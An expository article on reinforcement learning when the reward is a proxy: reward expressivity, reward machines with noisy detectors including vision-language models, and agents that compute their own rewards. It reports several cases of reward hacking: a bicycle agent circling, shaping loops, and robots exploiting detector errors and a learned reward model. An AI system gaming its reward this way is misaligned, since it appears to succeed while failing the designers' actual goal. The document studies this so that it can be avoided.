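# Reinforcement learning without a ground-truth reward, and agents that learn their own reward structure

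## What reinforcement learning assumes about reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, to build programs that play chess and Go, and to further train language models that can already predict text. In the textbook setting, somebody supplies the reward, and the standard algorithms train the agent to collect as much of it as possible over time without checking whether it is the right reward.

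### States, actions and return

A common teaching example is a grid of cells, four wide and three high. One cell is a wall, the top-right cell is a goal, and the cell below the goal holds a fire. The agent starts at the bottom left. Its *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are moving up, down, left or right. The *reward function* gives a number for each step: +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the fire and 0 for anything else. Reaching the goal or the fire ends the episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. For example, one policy is to go up to the top row and then right.

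The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the goal, at five moves, has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while a nine-move detour has a return of about 0.43, so discounting alone favours faster routes. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, averaged over any chance events in the environment.

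The agent learns in a loop in which it observes its state, acts, receives a reward, lands in a new state and updates its estimates. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent keeps a table with an estimate for every pair of state and action. Each estimate is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the new state. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that each update goes halfway, and that the agent happens to reach the goal from the cell to its left. The estimate for "right" in that cell rises to 0.5. The next time the agent enters that cell from one cell further back, it receives no reward, but the target is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for that earlier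 move rises to 0.225. Over many episodes, the value of the goal spreads backwards through the grid, and the agent increasingly picks the moves with the highest estimates while still trying others now and then.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on or plans with. The two can differ even in the grid. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used a version in which 35% of moves slip sideways. They wanted an agent that, when next to the fire, chooses a move that cannot end in the flames and waits for a slip to carry it forward. They computed a reward function under which only the two policies that do this are optimal, and compared it with the usual +1 and −1. Across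 50 runs, Q-learning on the usual reward settled on slightly different policies. More training would not have helped, because different behaviour is optimal under the usual reward.

When nobody can write the reward by hand, a *reward model* can take its place. This is a function that learns to predict reward from data such as human comparisons, labels or demonstrations, but it is still a proxy for the intended reward. With comparisons, people pick the better of two stretches of behaviour, and training fits the function so that it tends to score the preferred stretch higher.

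*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged. Randløv and Alstrøm described an early case in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so each forward-and-back trip adds 1 to the total reward. With no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

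Bonuses of this sort are *shaping* rewards. Designers add them because a reward that arrives only at the goal makes for slow learning. The repair for the bicycle came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. *Potential-based shaping* assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state and adds to each step from s to s′ the extra reward

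F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, let the potential rise by 3 from each position to the next. A step forward still earns +2, but a step back now earns −4, so the round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus. The bonuses cancel on any route, because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. If the final state's potential is set to zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from the positive linear rescaling familiar from utility theory, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

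A good potential approximates the value of the best policy. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen's slides use the negative distance to the goal divided by 0.8. However, the guarantee concerns the designer's original reward. If that reward is a poor proxy, potential-based shaping leads the agent to the same bad optimum faster.

### Five assumptions in one

To train an agent on the +1 and −1 of the grid and expect good behaviour, a designer has to assume several things at once:

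- A scalar reward, one number per step, can express the goal at all.
- The designer wrote that reward correctly. The cautious fire-avoider shows how easily a natural choice of numbers misses.
- The system detects the reward's terms correctly. "+1 for entering the goal" needs something that determines whether the agent has entered the goal, and outside a simulator that something is a sensor or a classifier.
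- The reward reaches the learner, on every step on which it is due.
- The reward stays fixed and beyond the agent's influence. The agent can earn it but cannot change how it works.

Researchers often combine most of these assumptions into a single *ground-truth reward assumption*, that the reward given to the learner is the true reward, correctly interpreted. But the assumptions can fail separately, and the failures need different remedies. A perfectly written rule is of little use if the camera is faulty, and better sensors will not repair a rule that leaves out what the designer cared about.

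### Can a scalar reward express the goal?

The *reward hypothesis*, stated in 2004 by Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers long used this as a working premise. Abel and colleagues later asked a more precise question, which was whether, if a designer can sort every policy into acceptable and unacceptable, there is always a reward function that gives the acceptable policies higher value.

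"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" shows that some tasks can't be captured by a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but on nothing earlier. One counterexample is the task of always moving in the same direction in a grid, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

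A smaller task from the same paper shows why. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Whether a policy is acceptable therefore depends on the combination of its two actions, but each action is rewarded separately. In the simplest case, the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, so a policy's value is a fixed multiple of the reward for its action in the first state plus a fixed multiple of the reward for its action in the second. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives a sum in which each of the four possible rewards appears once. Adding the values of the two unacceptable policies gives the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the unacceptable ones.

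Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and checked whether each set had a matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a model of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for anyone who designs a reward in a simulator and deploys the agent elsewhere.

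Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals qualify. They represent a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, a history being a finite record of what the agent observed and did. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. Under this reading, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the classical foundation of expected utility:

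- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference, is new and concerns time. Write t·A for a first step t followed by the future A, and u for the utility that the other four axioms guarantee. The new axiom then amounts to

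u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting the same first step t in front of two futures, A and B, may shrink the difference in their utilities by a factor that depends only on t, but it can never reverse that difference. If B is the empty history, with utility zero, the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the ordinary discounted return with a discount that may vary from step to step.

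The two-state task violates this axiom. Whichever of the two actions the agent takes first, the designer wants the other one next, so changing the first action reverses the designer's preference between futures. Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state also records the agent's last move, a reward for repeating that move can express "always move in the same direction". A reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that gives rewards according to which events have happened and in what order, provides this kind of memory.

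Some goals that depend on risk can also be expressed as Markov rewards by adding information to the state. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first amount, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward on the original states produces that behaviour, but one can if the state includes the first amount.

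Memory does not help with every goal. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise earnings while keeping its average safety score from going negative. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 2 with a score of −1, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and scores +1 on safety. If each plan is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with B has an average safety score of 0, which is allowed, and earns 1, while the mixture with A earns only 0.5. The company now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the only best policy for a constrained goal may be a random one, such as foraging half the time, whereas maximising an expected scalar reward always leaves at least one best policy without randomness. In practice, goals like this need an algorithm that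 handles the constraint separately.

Completeness can be doubted for a different reason. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point to the argument in ethics that some values, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure. A designer who believes this would have to abandon the belief to write a scalar reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most of the problems in each of three classes: problems with several objectives, risk-sensitive problems, and "modal" problems, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

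So the reward hypothesis is false if "reward" means a Markov reward on whatever states the designer happens to have. It is much closer to true if the designer can enlarge the state, and the exceptions are then mainly hard constraints, some attitudes to risk, and values that resist comparison. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as a notation whose meaning is the preference they induce. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions can state the same goal. They suspect that the accounts of goals studied so far are a small part of what is possible.

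A goal can pass all these tests even if the agent can't be sure when it has achieved it. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. A reward machine can easily express this goal. In the paper's experiments, the robot receives a reward of 1 during training for delivering real gold and nothing for pyrite, so it can learn where to dig even though it never observes which metal it has. Once deployed, it acts without that reward. For future work, Li and colleagues propose to "relax the assumption of access to ground-truth rewards" during training as well. Nothing in training would then correct the robot's guess about which metal it is carrying. They define ground-truth rewards as those the machine outputs when every term in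 it, such as "has dug up gold", has its correct truth value. This definition takes the written machine as given, so the proposal stops assuming that the reward is detected and delivered correctly but still assumes that the rule itself is right.

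## When the agent cannot tell whether the reward conditions are met

Autonomous cars can have the same problem as the mining robot. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that loses reward for driving through a red light. If slush on the camera lens, glare from the sun or a truck in front hides the light, the car cannot tell whether it has broken the rule. Reward machines are useful for studying this problem because they separate the rule from the detection of the events it depends on.

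### Reward machines and labelling functions

Formally, a reward machine consists of:

- a finite set of states U, including a starting state u₀, and a set F of terminal states that end the task;
- a set AP of *propositions*, which are statements such as "the robot has just dug up gold", each true or false on a given step;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions true on this step and gives the next machine state;
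- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives the reward.

The machine for the gold-mining robot has three states: "no gold yet", where it starts, "has gold", and a terminal state. Digging up gold moves the machine from "no gold yet" to "has gold" and gives a reward of 0. Arriving at the depot ends the task and gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in "has gold", or 0 if it is in "no gold yet". On any other step, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0.

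The *labelling function* L connects the machine to the world. It takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the set of propositions that are true on that step. In the four-by-four mining grid, "gold" is true when the robot digs anywhere in the right-hand column, and "depot" is true when it reaches the bottom-left corner. Engineers usually have to build L by hand for each environment. Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that engineers often rely on the environment's internal state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

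The robot's location does not determine its reward, since arriving at the depot can earn 1 or 0, but the location and the machine state together do. If the world is in state s, the machine is in state u and the agent takes action a, the probability of moving to the pair (s′, u′) is

P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Neither expression contains anything from before the current step, so the reward is Markov on these pairs. Q-learning then works as usual, with a table entry for each combination of location, machine state and action. The best policy is also simple: look for gold in "no gold yet" and go to the depot in "has gold".

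### Hiding the labels

All of this requires the agent to know the machine state, and therefore the true labels. Li and colleagues drop that requirement in their 2024 paper. The labelling function still determines the true reward, but the agent can query only a detector. They call this detector an *abstraction model* and define it as any function from the history of observations and actions to features that matter for the task. It can be a sensor, a trained classifier or a large pretrained model, and its output may be wrong. After training, when the true rewards stop, the agent has only its observations and the detector.

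Three theorems describe the resulting problem. It is equivalent to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model in which the agent's observations do not fully reveal the state (Theorem 4.1). The hidden state is the pair of world state and machine state. Equivalence means that every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that behaves identically after the same history and has the same expected return. Any POMDP method therefore applies in principle.

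The choice of detector does not affect the best achievable behaviour (Theorem 4.2). The detector computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so a policy with enough memory could reproduce that output or ignore it. A good detector does, however, make a good policy easier to learn.

Theorem 4.3 concerns whether seeing the true labels would help the agent. In a fully observable environment it would not, because the labels are a function of states and actions the agent has already seen. The mining robot knows where it has dug, and it can learn from training rewards to dig in the right-hand column. But in a partially observable environment, labels can carry new information. Li and colleagues describe a world that is in one of two conditions with equal probability, never changes and always looks the same. A different action earns a reward of 1 in each condition. A proposition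 is true in only one of the conditions, so an agent that sees the labels soon knows which action to take, while an agent without them can only guess.

### Three ways to track the machine state

A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could in principle learn a good policy directly from the history. To make use of the known machine, Li and colleagues instead split the agent into an inference module and a policy. The inference module produces a *belief*, which is a probability for each machine state, and the policy chooses actions from the observations and that belief. The ideal belief is Pr(uₜ | hₜ), where uₜ is the machine state at step t and hₜ is the history so far.

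In the mining example, the robot recognises the depot without error but can only estimate the probability that each cell yields gold. It assigns 0.8 to each of the four cells that do, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two cells in the second column that contain worthless iron pyrite.

*Naive* inference treats the detector's best guess as fact and updates the machine accordingly. If the cut-off is 50%, the cell at 0.6 counts as gold. After digging there, the robot is certain it has gold, so it carries pyrite to the depot. Each estimate builds on the previous one, so a single mistake affects every later step.

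*Independent Belief Updating*, or IBU, keeps the probabilities. For every previous machine state u′ and every possible set σ of true propositions, it works out where the machine would go and adds up the probabilities:

ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)(σ), summed over all u′ and σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u,

where M(hₜ)(σ) is the probability that the detector gives to σ. When the robot digs at the cell with probability 0.3, its belief that it has gold rises from 0 to 0.3. If it digs there again, the belief becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and a third dig makes it 0.657. After k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which exceeds 0.97 by the tenth. The correct belief stays at 0.3 throughout, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

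The problem persists even with a much better sensor. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) consider an office robot that must fetch coffee. Two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not a machine is present. Coffee is so rare that a single detection raises its probability only to 0.6513. If the robot then pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell with the same reading, IBU raises the belief to 0.8783 and then to 0.9573, although the repeated reading adds no new information.

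Whether a repeated reading should change the estimate depends on why the sensor makes mistakes. If its mistakes were independent between readings, the probability of coffee after two detections would be about 0.995 by Bayes' rule. If the same cause produces the same mistake each time, the probability is still 0.6513. IBU's figure of 0.8783 is wrong in both cases, and would be correct only if the presence of coffee in that cell were redrawn independently at random at every step.

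Parac and colleagues use IBU in their experiments and report that this flaw made little practical difference. However, another of their results suggests that accumulating small errors can be a problem more generally. When all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, an agent with a correct handwritten machine did worse than one that had learned its machine from data. With the handwritten machine, the estimated probability that the task was already finished grew slightly at every step, which could end the episode early.

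One fix is to count the evidence from each cell only once. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the agent maintains a belief about the propositions themselves and revises it as new sensor measurements arrive. According to Li and colleagues, such solutions depend on a small set of distinct states. In an unlimited state space, such as that of camera images, the agent may never see the same state twice, and the labels of similar states may be linked in many different ways.

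The proposed method, *Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM), predicts the machine state directly from the whole history. It is typically implemented as a recurrent network trained on histories paired with the true machine state at each step. These histories can include robots that dug repeatedly in one place without finding gold, so the network can learn how the labels depend on each other instead of assuming they are independent.

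### Which methods could a perfect detector rescue?

Li and colleagues call an inference method *consistent* if some ideal detector would make the method's belief exactly right after every history. In fully observable environments, all three methods are consistent, since the detector could reproduce the true labels or, for TDM, the true machine state. In partially observable environments, only TDM is guaranteed to be consistent.

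The counterexample for Naive again uses an unchanging world with two equally likely conditions and uninformative observations. Proposition A is true in only one condition, and the machine moves from its starting state to a final state as soon as A is true. The correct belief that the machine is in the final state stays at 0.5, but Naive can only give 0 or 1.

For IBU, suppose now that the observation reveals the condition half of the time. The first observation is blank, and the next reveals that A was never true. After the blank, the belief in the final state is correctly 0.5. It should then drop to 0, but IBU can move probability only along the machine's transitions, and none leads out of the final state, so the 0.5 stays there whatever the detector outputs.

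The positive half of the result is weaker than it may look. All three methods are consistent in gold mining because it is fully observable, yet Naive and IBU both fail there with the robot's imperfect detector.

### How the methods behaved

Li and colleagues tested the methods on gold mining and on three harder environments. For the harder ones, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, with true labels and true machine states, and trained the policies with PPO, a standard algorithm for neural-network policies. They averaged the results over eight runs. They compared the methods with an "oracle" agent that had access to the true labelling function and with a policy that had memory but no reward machine. TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and reached similar final returns in every environment. The memory-only policy made little progress in any of them, although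 it could in theory have succeeded.

In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and then returns home. Each stage earns a reward of 1, and the penalty for running a red light arrives only when the agent gets home. The camera faces forwards, so the agent can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The light is usually red less than half of the time, so an agent using naive inference concludes that no violation has occurred. This agent learned to reverse through the intersection whatever the colour of the light. An agent using IBU or TDM includes the chance of a violation in its belief, and it learned to face the light and wait for green.

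The result reverses in Kitchen, where a cleaning robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen, so a detector that gives each chore a probability of 1/3 is correct. But IBU treats every step outside the kitchen as a new chance for the chore to be done, so after t steps its belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or about 0.98 after ten steps. With IBU, the robot wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores. Naive inference rounds 1/3 down to "not done", which is overconfident, but the robot then enters the kitchen and can see what needs doing. With TDM, the robot keeps the correct probability of 1/3 and also enters the kitchen.

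In Colour Matching, a robot car is given the name of one of 18 colours and must touch the pillar of that colour, then enter a portal. All three methods learned good policies, even though only TDM estimated the machine state accurately when Li and colleagues tested them on random driving. According to Li and colleagues, the detectors are least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the trained car can avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. An agent can therefore learn to avoid situations where a detector is uncertain, provided the reward it trains on is correct.

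The gold mining results matched the arithmetic. The Naive robot took pyrite to the depot, the IBU robot dug repeatedly in the same cells, and the TDM robot dug in several different cells before leaving. The TDM used here was IBU with an update only on the first dig in each cell. The 2022 paper also varied the size of the detector's errors in a similar grid. Taking the most likely label worked well as long as the errors were small everywhere, but failed as soon as one cell fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. IBU did poorly overall, while counting each cell once was much more robust.

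### Vision-language models as detectors

A detector that needs no training for the task would make these methods far more practical. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the agent, shown as a red triangle. On 100 test episodes, the resulting beliefs were nearly as accurate as those from a detector trained on true labels. The test was narrow, because the pictures were clean drawings and the researchers trained no policy with GPT-4o in the loop. They also used it only with Naive and IBU, since TDM needs a detector that predicts the states of one particular machine.

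In November 2026, Parac and Ardon reported a much fuller test with Gemma-4-31B, a newer vision-language model. It labelled propositions with 99.6% accuracy on a simple grid of coloured shapes. In a simulated scene where a robot arm handles a drawer, a window and a cube, overall accuracy was 85.7% but varied widely between propositions. Accuracy was 99.3% for whether the cube was in the drawer, but only 59.0% for whether the window was fully open. Answering "no" every time to the window question would have scored 63.9%, because the window was open in 36.1% of the frames.

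The RM-VLM method improves on IBU by using measured rates of false alarms and missed detections for each proposition. It also uses constraints on the world, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can be open, or that every object has both a colour and a shape. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the detector reports "red" but no shape, the belief that the robot has reached a red object stays at about 6%. If it reports "red" and "circle" together, that belief rises to about 84%.

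The table gives the share of successful episodes in the robot-arm scene, where the last column replaces the model's labels with true ones.

| Task | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

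Part of the gain comes from extra machine states, such as "unlocked", which the Naive and IBU versions did not have. The remaining gap is on the only task that requires the detector to recognise a closed drawer and window. On that task, a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same labels, so how much a poor detector hurts performance also depends on the learning algorithm.

Small error rates matter because an episode contains many labels. Parac and Ardon flipped labels at random on a grid task in which the agent visits six objects in a required colour order. A 2% flip rate corrupted the Naive machine state in 46% of episodes. Success fell to 0.55 with Naive and to zero with IBU, compared with 0.79 with the fuller belief.

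Those flips were independent, but real errors are often correlated. When Parac and Ardon trained a small network to copy the model's labels, it was almost perfect on the simple grid, which suggests that the model's scattered mistakes had averaged out. On "window open", the network was right only 58.3% of the time, so it had learned the model's mistakes too. The RM-VLM belief does not solve this problem, because it still treats the detector's errors on successive frames as independent.

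*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a study of robots that carry out a sequence of commands, raises the same concern about its own simulations. Its robots moved on to the next command when a detector reported success. Corrupting 10% of the reports did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success hurt most, because the robot moved on too early. Missed successes did only moderate damage, but the simulated errors were independent, so the next check usually detected the success. A real detector may miss the same success repeatedly, which could leave the robot stuck on one command for a long time.

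Current detectors have had mixed results on recorded robot footage. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an open detector that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on held-out data from one type of robot arm. *FailBench* (2026) gathers 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources and shows that a single detector's score can vary widely between sources, so a high score on one robot is weak evidence that a detector will do well on another.

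Accuracy on recordings is also a poor guide to how a detector will perform once a policy trains against it. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a robot was rewarded using progress scores from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The models failed mainly through reward hacking. They repeatedly missed brief events and gave credit for being close to the goal or lined up with it. Such errors are *systematic*, meaning they depend on a feature the agent may learn to produce, whereas a *random* error is independent of what the agent does, given the true reward.

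Systematic errors can be hard to notice. *CriticHack* (2026) describes training runs in which robots acted on the wrong object more and more often even as their success rate at the real task rose. The reward model still separated successes from failures overall, so an engineer who checked its accuracy and the robots' success rate would have found nothing wrong.

### What the best method still needs

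TDM avoids this kind of hacking in Li and colleagues' experiments because the detector only informs the policy, and the reward comes from the true labels. Its main drawback is that training needs true rewards and the detector needs histories marked with the true states of one particular machine, so a new task requires a new detector. Li and colleagues warn that deploying TDM could lead to poor outcomes if some transitions occur too rarely in the data for a detector to learn them.

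RM-VLM needs much less ground-truth information, because its vision-language model works without task-specific training and its policy learns from rewards computed from the belief instead of true rewards. But computing the belief requires error rates, which are estimated by comparing the model's labels with true labels on a small set of episodes, and a bad estimate can make the policy fail. On the six-object task with 5% of labels flipped, assuming double the actual error rate reduced success from 0.52 to zero, though assuming half the rate made no real difference. Parac and Ardon also trained the policies with expert-written reward machines, and chose which version of each policy to keep by measuring its true success in the environment.

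## Agents that compute their own rewards and learn the rule behind them

The mining robot had a written rule and received true rewards while it trained. Without those rewards, an agent has to recognise the events that the rule mentions and compute its own reward at every step. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, following the proposal at the end of the 2024 paper. Their method still assumes that the rule is right. Other researchers have dropped that assumption too, and let the agent infer the rule from outcomes, noisy rewards or another agent's behaviour.

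### From labelled recordings to rewards

One of the two test environments, GeoGrid, is an eight-by-eight grid with six objects, one for each combination of three colours and two shapes. Their positions change at random between episodes. The five propositions are "red", "green", "blue", "triangle" and "circle", and each is true when the agent stands on an object with that property.

Before it sees any task, the agent learns this vocabulary from recorded trajectories in which every state comes with the correct truth value of every proposition. Any standard method for training a classifier will do. A person then writes a task as a reward machine over the same propositions, for example "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". The agent practises in an environment that supplies no reward at all. On each step, it

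1. picks an action from its policy, given the environment state s and the machine state u;
2. observes the new state s′ and runs the classifier on it, which gives a set of propositions ω̂;
3. moves the machine to u′ = δᵤ(u, ω̂) and computes the reward r = δᵣ(u, ω̂);
4. updates the policy as if r had come from the environment.

The agent treats the classifier's output as fact, so this is naive inference in the sense of the previous section. It maximises the return on a substitute task, in which the learned classifier replaces the true labelling function. How closely this task matches the true one depends on the classifier's accuracy in the states the policy visits, which may look very different from the recordings.

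AGILE, a 2018 system by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, had already trained an agent with a learned model of success. This reward model learned from instructions paired with scenes that satisfied them, and it used the scenes the agent produced as counterexamples. The agent earned a reward whenever the model classified its scene as satisfying the instruction. Once the agent became competent, correct scenes ended up among the counterexamples, so AGILE left out the agent's highest-scoring scenes. The model also evaluated one scene at a time, so it could not check whether events had happened in the right order. Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses the reward machine to track the order and needs no example of a finished task.

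### Estimating progress from single propositions

An agent that computes its reward correctly still learns little if the reward is always zero. A robot arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so "red box lifted" stays false for whole episodes and the reward machine never leaves its starting state. The remedy is potential-based shaping, with an estimate of the best achievable return as the potential.

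The difficulty is getting that estimate for a task nobody has seen before. Five propositions already allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically different conditions, so the agent can't learn a value for each one. Instead, it learns two values per proposition from the recordings, one for making the proposition true and one for making it false. That makes ten for GeoGrid. Each value lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the sooner and more reliably the agent could get there from its current state. Li and colleagues then combine them with three approximations:

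- V(A or B) ≈ max(V(A), V(B))
- V(A and B) ≈ min(V(A), V(B))
- V(s, u) ≈ the maximum, over all transitions out of u, of V(φ) · (r + γ v(u′))

In the last line, φ is the condition on a transition, r is the transition's reward and v(u′) is a rough value for the machine state it leads to. The agent calculates v by working backwards through the machine alone, ignoring where it will be in the environment. In GeoGrid, this calculation discounts each transition as though it took ten steps.

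Suppose the next transition requires a red triangle and gives no reward yet. Suppose also that the value for "red" is 0.8, the value for "triangle" is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and the next machine state has a value of 0.9. The condition takes the smaller of the values for "red" and "triangle", 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.405. If the agent moves towards a triangle and the value for "triangle" rises to 0.6, the estimate becomes 0.486, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.486 − 0.405, or about 0.03. Moving towards something red would not have changed the estimate, because only the smaller value counts.

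These estimates can be badly wrong. The minimum is never too low but may be far too high. An agent between a red circle and a green triangle is close to "red" and close to "triangle", although the red triangle may be in the opposite corner. If two conditions can't hold together, the true value is zero, but the minimum can still be large. The maximum can be too low. "X or not X" is true immediately, but reaching either X or its opposite might be hard. The third formula also assumes that the agent can pursue one transition without accidentally triggering another.

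Because potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, such errors should only slow learning down. In their experiments, though, Li and colleagues left out the discount and used the plain difference between successive estimates as the reward. They report that this worked significantly better in every case, but it removes the guarantee that the best policies stay the same. In the example, a step towards the triangle would earn a reward of 0.081, and a step back would bring a penalty of 0.081. The penalty comes one step later and is discounted to 0.073, so the round trip yields a small net reward. This is the same flaw as in the circling bicycle example, on a much smaller scale. Only the scores under the true labels can show whether it did any harm.

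### What the agents learned

The recordings for GeoGrid were 5,000 trajectories of random movement. For the second environment, DrawerWorld, the researchers steered a simulated robot arm by hand through 350 trajectories with two drawers and three boxes. They never handled more than one box in a trajectory, so that a task with three boxes would be new to the agent.

They compared the full method with five alternatives. Two were reduced versions of the same method, one without shaping and one with a potential that depended only on the machine state. Two imitated the recordings. One copied actions given a description of the task in temporal logic, and the other copied trajectories that had earned some reward on the task. The last was a learned reward model, which predicted the reward for each task directly from the history of observations and also supplied estimates for shaping. The reward model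 and the second imitator had the advantage of access to the test tasks beforehand.

The table gives the average return over five runs, computed with the true labels. The last column gives the best return of any recorded trajectory.

| Task | Full method | No shaping | Machine-state shaping | Reward model | Imitation from formulas | Imitation of successes | Best recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
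| Three triangles in colour order | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The same, as often as possible | 5.36 | 4.68 | 5.27 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3 |
| All six objects in colour order | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.84 | −0.85 | 1 |
| Hold the red box | 1538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 736 |
| Lift each box in order | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
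| Uncover and lift the green box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent lifted all three boxes in order, although it had never been shown how, and held the red box about twice as long as in the best recording. On the task with forbidden triangles, the imitators scored −0.84 and −0.85, compared with −0.84 for the average recording, so they had learned to perform about as badly as the random policy they copied. Shaping by machine state alone was nearly enough in the grid, but it achieved nothing with the robot arm because it gives a bonus only when the machine changes state, and random movement doesn't cause that.

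The reward model failed in two ways. In GeoGrid it predicted a reward close to zero for most trajectories, probably because the recordings contained so few successes. In DrawerWorld it predicted large rewards, which the agent collected while its return under the true labels stayed near zero. The agent was therefore reward hacking a model trained for exactly these tasks. The full method learned from the same recordings, but its own rewards were much better aligned with the true ones, and whenever the agent's self-computed return rose, its true return rose too. This is plausibly because recordings without a complete success still contain plenty of evidence about individual propositions. For example, no trajectory showed all three boxes being lifted, but each box was lifted in some trajectories.

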